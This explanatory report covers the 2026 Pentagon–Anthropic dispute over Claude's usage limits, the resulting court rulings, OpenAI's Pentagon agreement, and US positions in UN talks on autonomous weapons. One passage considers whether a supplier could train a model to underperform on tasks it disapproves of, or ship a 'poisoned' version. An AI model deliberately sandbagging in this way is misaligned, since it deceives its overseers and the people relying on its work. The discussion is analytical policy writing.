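Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute, and most of the facts it sets out are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

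Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits had not worried the Pentagon earlier. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy extended this demand to every AI supplier. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

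Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office. His objection on weapons was mainly technical. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave.

He also objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds the location records of millions of people. A team of analysts has time to follow only a few hundred of them, so most people keep some privacy. An AI model could compile a file on everyone without any new data collection or change in the law.

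The Pentagon worried that the limits could require it to get Anthropic's approval during operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the exceptions as a concession, but a commander who had to call for one during an operation could see the arrangement as a veto.

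### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

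Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that military decisions belong to the department and that the company had never objected to any particular operation.

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and a broader ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic by any company that did business with the military. Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

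Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court and that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott. Several departments, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting off access within days.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

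### The OpenAI agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its business with the government.

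According to the contract language that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its system "for all lawful purposes", but may not let it direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy" says that a human must be in control. In the blog post *Perfectly Transparent*, drew337494 mocked this as a commitment to "not-quite prohibiting" such uses.

The criticism has merit because the clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only that weapons allow for human judgment, and the United States holds that international humanitarian law does not require human control either. Read literally, the clause may therefore prohibit very little.

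OpenAI relied more on how it supplies the model. It offers the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check how customers use the model, and keeps some of its staff involved. OpenAI said that these arrangements, together with the contract and existing law and policy, made it confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons. Because the Pentagon cannot install the model on a drone, the model cannot run a weapon that works without a radio link. Cloud-only supply is weaker protection against a system in which software on a distant server chooses targets for many connected drones. In that case, the Pentagon's restraint would depend on the contract and on what OpenAI's classifiers could detect.

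The agreement also gave OpenAI more technical influence over its model than Anthropic had over Claude. Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, while OpenAI would continue to run and update its safeguards. OpenAI's arrangement removed an explicit contractual ban on something the law might allow, but it did not obviously reduce the risk of a supplier interfering, if that was the Pentagon's main fear.

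Amodei told his staff in a message that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for it in a public statement. Anthropic repeated in the same statement that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

OpenAI changed its terms within days. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism by announcing additions that he said would prevent domestic spying. Altman also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. According to The Intercept, the company's shifting explanations raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. But if Altman's account is right, the Pentagon accepted a restriction on potentially lawful uses, since much of the National Security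 Agency's work is legal, and its objection to limits from suppliers was less absolute than Hegseth's public statements suggested.

OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, allows the defence secretary to exclude a risky source from sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, and the orders of 27 February, in San Francisco. Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

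In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system.

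Michael had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", and conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March and with the government's continuing talks about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

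Her ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

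On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He held that Hegseth had not violated the 2018 law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

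The two rulings can partly coexist because they concern different laws. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, since Lin found unlawful retaliation where the Washington majority found no violation. Lin also examined the Pentagon's reasons more closely, testing its claims against its own conduct and finding a pretext, whereas the Washington majority left more of the judgement about risk to the secretary.

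On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

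No settlement has become public. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business with the government and with defence contractors, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them.

By September, the Pentagon had begun to deploy other companies' models adapted for military use and was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to give the company that work.

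### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

News reports citing anonymous sources have linked Claude to the American operations in Venezuela and Iran. The official record is much less specific. In their April order, the D.C. Circuit judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That confirms some operational use, but it does not identify a country or a task.

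In his memo, Michael also complained that "during a time of active military operations", Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in warfighting systems. In a later declaration, he traced this to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Lin's account does not name the operation, and the government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to this use of its technology, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

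The official accounts therefore support only the conclusions that American forces used Claude in connection with operations and that one such use caused friction. They don't establish whether Claude summarised reports, helped planners or suggested targets.

Claude's use in either country would not by itself show that the Pentagon had broken Anthropic's terms. If Claude recommended a target and an officer decided whether to strike, Claude was a decision support system, which the ban on autonomous warfare did not cover. Trump's order also let the Pentagon keep using Claude for six months, so wartime use in March would have been consistent with the order.

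### What "lawful" leaves open

Whether "any lawful use" is a serious limit depends on what the law prohibits. The law restricts mass surveillance much more than autonomous weapons, because the Constitution and several statutes limit the government's power to search and monitor Americans. The table shows what each kind of rule would mean for a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human approving each strike.

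| Kind of rule | Effect on such a weapon | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Attacks must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and include precautions. In the US view, human control is not a separate requirement | States together |
| Acts of Congress | No ban. The Pentagon must report approvals and waivers to Congress | Congress and the president |
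| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials must review the weapon, unless one of them obtains a waiver | The Pentagon |
| Anthropic's terms | No use of Claude in it | Both parties to the contract |
| An "any lawful use" clause | No further limit | Both parties to the contract |

Suppose the Pentagon wants an AI model to direct drones that hunt enemy fighters in a town. Its lawyers conclude that the drones can tell fighters from civilians well enough to satisfy the law of war. No treaty or statute bans the weapon, so the main remaining obstacle is the directive. The Pentagon can approve the drones under the directive, waive the review, or rewrite the directive. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" has no contractual ground to object at any stage.

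A use that breached the directive might still count as lawful under the contract. The directive is department policy, and OpenAI's clause lists "law", "regulation" and "Department policy" separately, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference. If a contract mentions only lawful use, it is unclear whether an operation that skipped the senior review would break it.

It is also unclear how a supplier would find out whether a use was lawful. The facts that determine whether an attack is lawful, such as what the commander knew and how many civilians were nearby, are usually classified. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide what "lawful" means, and an outside court would rarely be able to review their decisions.

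The word "lawful" still excludes deliberate attacks on civilians, for example, and officers who order them can face prosecution. But it adds nothing to the duties the armed forces already have.

### A vendor's limits or the government's

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company for a bad judgement about war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

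In practice, "lethal autonomous warfare" also has no precise boundary. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers drones that must search for a scattered tank formation. If Anthropic and a commander interpreted the terms differently, they might discover the disagreement in the middle of an operation. Contractors had also built Claude into their own products, so Anthropic's rules could affect weapons and software it had never seen. If several suppliers each set their own rules, a commander could hardly know what was allowed.

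The Pentagon's concern about future versions of Claude also deserves weight, even though the evidence against Anthropic is weak. A company shapes a model's behaviour through training, and a customer cannot inspect the result as it could inspect ordinary software. A supplier with strong moral views could, in principle, train a model to perform badly at tasks the supplier disapproved of. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss such a change. The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing than Lin to let the secretary act on the risk.

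Anthropic's case rests partly on the fact that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. It is normal for a manufacturer to refuse to supply a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Claude can make errors that its developers did not foresee, and the danger grows when it acts with little supervision. Anthropic was telling the Pentagon that Claude was not good enough for a particular job, which a careful buyer would want to know.

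The company could also say that refusing to sell does not amount to a veto, because the Pentagon can buy from others. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. The law changes slowly, while AI can make an old legal power far more intrusive within a year or two. Until legislators update the law, a company that helps create the new capability bears some responsibility for how customers use it.

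That argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic has expertise on whether Claude can reliably identify a combatant, but an AI company has no special authority on the political question of how much the government should know about its citizens. Amodei's position on weapons was also partly political. In a January essay he had called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI in democracies, and a more reliable model would not necessarily have removed that concern.

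The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms, but it gives much weaker support to a government-wide ban or a boycott by companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with defence. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defended the Washington ruling on the ground that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Lin had also accepted that the military could refuse such a supplier. The judges disagreed about how far the government may go beyond ending the relationship, so neither ruling settles whether a supplier ought to set limits.

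The dispute showed how little one supplier's refusal can achieve. The Pentagon found another company the same day, and by September it was ready to move all its classified AI work to other models. A supplier's limit can delay a use or make it public, but will stop it only if every capable competitor adopts and keeps the same limit.

### What Congress has done

Congress could close much of the gap, because an "any lawful use" clause excludes whatever the law prohibits. If Congress banned a class of autonomous weapons, a supplier that had accepted the clause could again object to that use, now on statutory grounds. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. Lawmakers can see what the Pentagon has approved from the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons and the notices of waivers, but these do not limit what it can approve.

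The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would go further by putting the directive's review into law, so a use that skipped the review would be plainly unlawful. But the bill would not impose the ban that Anthropic wanted. An autonomous weapon that passed the review would be lawful, and a supplier bound by the clause would have to let the Pentagon use its model in that weapon.

The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty. In 2023 a group of lawmakers led by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a firmer rule, a ban on spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Their bill did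 not become law. American diplomats in Geneva have rejected meaningful human control as a standard for conventional weapons.

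## After the summit: US positions at the UN and in Geneva, February to December 2026

In the same month as the A Coruña summit, the UN General Assembly backed its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel deals with civilian uses of AI, so the vote is weak evidence of American policy on weapons. But it showed that the United States was willing to oppose an international AI project almost alone. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, which had joined the United States in voting against the 2025 resolution on military AI, did not vote against the panel.

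In June the United States stayed away from the exchanges on military AI in Geneva that resolution 80/58 had set up, as Klare reported. It thereby avoided supporting the process but gave up an easy way to get its views into the summary that the UN's disarmament office was to send to the First Committee.

American delegates still attended both of the CCW expert group's 2026 sessions in Geneva, from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September. In that group, unlike in the General Assembly, the United States could block any text it disliked.

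### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In March the expert group was discussing draft language that would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states supported either this phrase or "meaningful human control" as a binding standard from a weapon's design to its use. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

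Control means that someone can determine or limit what a weapon does, whereas good faith, judgment and care describe how people behave when they decide to use it.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt enemy artillery in a valley for six hours. She has studied the test results and has good reason to believe that all civilians have left. After two hours the enemy jams the radio link, and then a column of refugees enters the valley. If a treaty required human control, a court could ask whether anyone could still stop the drone, and whether six hours and a whole valley were tight enough limits to count as control. It might find that she broke the treaty even though she had been conscientious. Under the American wording, the court would ask whether she had judged honestly and carefully given what she knew at the launch, and the fact that nobody could recall the drone would not by itself decide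 the case.

The choice of words would also affect weapons not yet used. A control requirement could stop a weapon at the design stage if engineers had no way to let operators limit its attacks. The American good-faith standard would be harder for other governments to apply at that stage, because it depends on what particular people knew and thought, which outsiders usually learn only after an attack, if at all.

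But the American phrase covers a failure that a simple control standard could miss, in which an officer approves every recommended strike by reflex.

The word "control" also does not guarantee a strict rule. Russia accepted the word while opposing new prohibitions as firmly as the United States did. In September it told other governments that human control was important for complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide on the form and methods of that control.

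Neither phrase would have bound anyone in March. The group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. But governments expected any treaty negotiations to start from those elements, so they argued over them almost as if they were drafting a treaty.

### The expert group's last week

The group's three-year mandate was due to end in 2026, and its final session began on 31 August. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had circulated a new draft in June and discussed it with governments over the summer. He told delegates that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours, according to an automatic transcript of the opening meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

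Support for moving on to negotiations had grown quickly. A year earlier, 42 states had accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of all parties.

Many of these states were American allies. On the first day Brazil delivered a joint statement for 39 parties that considered the draft good enough to negotiate from. Eighteen of them were NATO members, including France, Germany and Italy. Montenegro and North Macedonia joined the statement although neither had endorsed the A Coruña document. Poland and the Baltic states had not endorsed the document either, and they did not join the statement.

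On Thursday 3 September the chair distributed a revised draft. He had removed one paragraph because it used the word "shall", which some delegations would not accept outside a treaty. He thought changing "shall" to "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

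The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for that day shows that the US delegation was also fairly positive about the draft. The delegation judged the text by three tests that Switzerland had proposed. It thought the draft dealt well with two of them, combining prohibitions with regulations and providing a solid basis for further work. Its remaining concern was the third, legal accuracy. It said the group had to state existing legal principles correctly and make clear when it was describing something else.

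The American delegate called this a technical exercise, but the two camps mainly disagree about whether human control is already part of the law or only good practice. A small edit that moved it from law to good practice would decide the dispute in Washington's favour. The chair sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, so the public transcript doesn't show how governments settled them.

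By Friday, diplomats were much less optimistic. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had also formally asked at least six countries for support on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus, which is plausible, since it would not have needed support just to block the text.

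The group adopted its report by consensus that day. The chair's summary of the agreed elements lists:

- a description of what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon system;
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- control and human judgment, and how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk, based on the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects;
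- responsibility and accountability.

Supporters of a treaty had wanted more. Austria complained that a few delegations had made "fundamental changes" at the last minute to text that governments had worked on for three years. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on applying judgment and control, and any ethical considerations. France listed several omissions, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

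Austria did not name the delegations it blamed. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, later said that the United States and Russia had watered the text down. The public record broadly supports her claim but does not link any particular deletion to the United States.

### What the United States said about the result

A week later, governments met to prepare for the Review Conference, the November meeting where the convention's parties would decide what to do next. There, the US delegation gave its fullest public account of its position that year, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

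The US delegation's statement was unusually warm for an administration that had spent a year attacking the UN's role in AI. It called the report a collective success and praised two parts of it. The first was the description of autonomous weapons, which governments had failed to agree on for years. An earlier draft referred to weapons and connected components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operating the system", which is close to the Pentagon's definition.

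The second was the passage on the role of humans. The United States, which six months earlier had refused to accept the words "human control", said the group had explained "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance" with humanitarian law.

The change was smaller than it looks, because in the agreed phrase "human" describes the judgment and not the control. Britain, which preferred this word order, explained that people make the judgments while states put control measures in place over their systems. Italy noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. A limit on a drone's flight time, set before launch, could therefore count as control even if nobody was watching the drone. The Pentagon's directive already requires such limits.

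The United States also described control as necessary for obeying the law, not as a separate legal duty. Under this view, a state that dispensed with control would not break the law by doing that alone. In practice the two positions have moved closer, because a government that agrees control and judgment are necessary for compliance will find it difficult to argue that a weapon without either complies.

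For future work, the delegation wanted "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. It named two unfinished subjects: how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The Pentagon has had its own rule on the second since 2023.

They also proposed that governments voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal obligations, to build confidence and inform the drafting. This resembles the work of the Political Declaration's groups, which the same administration had allowed to stop in 2025, but the new proposal covers only autonomous weapons and would leave out most decision support systems. India made a similar suggestion.

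The delegation's statement did not say whether the result should be binding, only that the group would need time and resources "regardless of the words of a future mandate". Other governments did not want to postpone that question. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything, and Switzerland said that more of the same would not match the urgency. Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days a year if governments merely renewed the old mandate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

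### The Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Governments had put forward several different plans.

| Proposed by | Next step | Legal status of the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability | They sought firm rules | – |
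| The conference chair | Negotiate a new protocol to the convention | Binding | Two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Left open | – |
| United States | Hold talks towards an agreement | Non-binding | Five years |
| **Outcome** | "Elaborate" a possible accord | Not settled | Two years, to 2028 |

*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that the United States still argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that guidelines would be better than new binding rules. The Red Cross answered that existing law does not adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons.

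The American proposal was consistent with the September request for a multi-year mandate, but Washington now specified the result, a set of non-binding guidelines. Five years was a reasonable period, since the group had needed three to agree on its elements and several of the hardest questions were still open. But it also showed little urgency, and armed forces could field many new weapons in that time. Semi-autonomous weapons were already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and Hehir pointed to media reports that fighters in Ukraine had begun to use fully autonomous ones.

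The three European governments sought a compromise between the two sides. Their plan would have let negotiations begin before settling whether the result would be binding. One diplomat told Reuters that the result could also combine binding and voluntary parts. Switzerland had said in September that it preferred a treaty but was open to such an arrangement.

Russia obstructed the talks most visibly. On the first day it blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

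The dispute went back at least to August, when Russia agreed to the expert group's rules of procedure only on condition that non-governmental bodies did not "politicise" the work or accuse states of anything. Russia also said that the arrangement set no precedent for later meetings, so it could reopen the question in November. Under the consensus rule, an argument about who may speak can use up time that governments need to discuss the substance. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Russia was still holding up the talks on Friday, the last scheduled day.

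The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November, when governments reached a compromise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported.

The verb "elaborate" can mean to explain or to draft, and the US delegation had used it in both senses in September. It spoke of "elaborating and clarifying" how existing rules apply, and of "the elaboration of an instrument". Supporters of a treaty can now argue that governments have agreed to write a text, and the United States can argue that it has agreed only to further expert work.

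The United States got the more important of its two requests, since nothing in the outcome obliges governments to produce a treaty. It did not get the five-year period it wanted. The shorter period keeps some pressure on governments, but the deadline falls before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Unless his administration changes its position, the United States will raise the same objection to a treaty in 2028 and will still be able to block one.

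Most reactions were gloomy. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, had wanted negotiations under way in 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that governments had put the problem off for two more years. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

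Activists blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, but advocacy groups considered Russia the main obstacle. Russia fought over procedure, while the United States proposed its own plan and accepted a compromise. The outcome does not show whether Washington would have blocked the chair's proposal by itself. As long as Russia was certain to object, the United States could keep opposing a treaty without having to be the one government that prevented it.

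In February the United States declined to endorse the recommendations in A Coruña, which prohibited nothing, but in September it joined a consensus in Geneva on prohibitions, risk reduction and accountability for autonomous weapons. The CCW's rules can explain much of this difference, which a reluctance to accept detailed text cannot. Nobody in Geneva could proceed without the United States, so it could insist on changes. In A Coruña it could ask for changes, but the other governments were free to go ahead without it.

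### Deals with partners and with China

In the month of the Review Conference, the United States concluded two agreements on AI that suited it better. With nine partners, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and its supply chains.

Britain, Japan and South Korea supported both the American-led San Francisco Declaration and REAIM's A Coruña document, so they evidently saw no conflict between them. India and Israel signed only the San Francisco Declaration. Its call to protect sensitive technology from others is easier to reconcile with a policy of American dominance in AI than the A Coruña recommendations, which limit the armed forces of the governments that follow them.

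The other agreement was with China. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader and vaguer than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for human "control" over it. The new one extends to other military decisions, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

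The word "major" matters as much. Decisions to begin a war or sink an aircraft carrier are clearly major. A decision to strike one truck probably is not, although software may recommend hundreds of such strikes in a day. If the agreement excludes such strikes, it does not affect the uses of AI that worry critics of systems like Lavender.

Neither government can easily check what the other's software does, but the agreement may still be useful. A shared principle gives officials a reason to meet, and they could start by defining "major" or by agreeing on how to warn each other after an accident. The A Coruña document also recommended that governments consider crisis communication. A direct arrangement between the United States and China would do more good than a general recommendation, because a misread AI warning or a mistaken drone attack would be most dangerous between those two countries.

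Other governments had no part in writing the Shenzhen agreement and cannot join it, and the two presidents can drop it at any time.

### REAIM without the great powers

It is unclear whether REAIM will continue. No government is known to have offered to host a fourth summit by early December 2026.

No group of middle powers is known to have taken over the training and exchanges that the Political Declaration was supposed to provide. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal helped lead its working groups and could in principle revive them without the United States, but they would lack the Pentagon's experience of testing and reviewing weapons. The A Coruña document encourages regional centres and shared knowledge, but endorsing governments would have to set these up and pay for them.

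There are good reasons to continue anyway. Most of the REAIM recommendations are useful to an army whatever its rivals do. If Kenya tests its targeting software properly, its own soldiers and civilians are safer, and it does not need American permission. Middle powers are also customers, so a defence ministry that buys AI from an American company can demand test results and audit trails as a condition of the sale. Several ministries that make the same demand have more influence than one.

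Patient drafting by other states can also shift the American position a little. The United States rejected "human control" in March but praised an agreed text on "control and human judgment" in September, after a large majority of states had kept the subject under discussion for three years. However, the United States took part in the negotiations throughout and had a veto, so the example does not show that governments could achieve the same from outside the negotiations.

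A more ambitious option is to write a treaty without the great powers. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still reduced mine use for many years. Autonomy is a harder case because it is largely software, and a photograph can prove that an army laid mines but not that a drone chose its own target.

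The main argument against continuing without the absent countries is that they build many of the military AI systems. A European army that uses American targeting software may be unable to follow the recommendations on record-keeping if the supplier will not disclose how the software works. Its forces may also fight beside American units that follow a different standard.

Some governments that want international rules also fear a split. South Korea, which helped found REAIM, told the September meeting on autonomous weapons that all the major states had to take part for the work to be practical and effective, and warned that separate efforts could undermine each other. South Africa supported a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention. The same concern applies to the REAIM summits, which are losing supporters, although neither country was speaking about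 REAIM, whose subject is broader.

On balance, REAIM has a better future as a place for armed forces to compare practical methods than as a source of declarations. Officers can exchange test procedures and lessons from accidents even if the United States and China send nobody. Another declaration with fewer endorsements would mainly show that support has shrunk. Even a modest programme would still need a host able to fund it.
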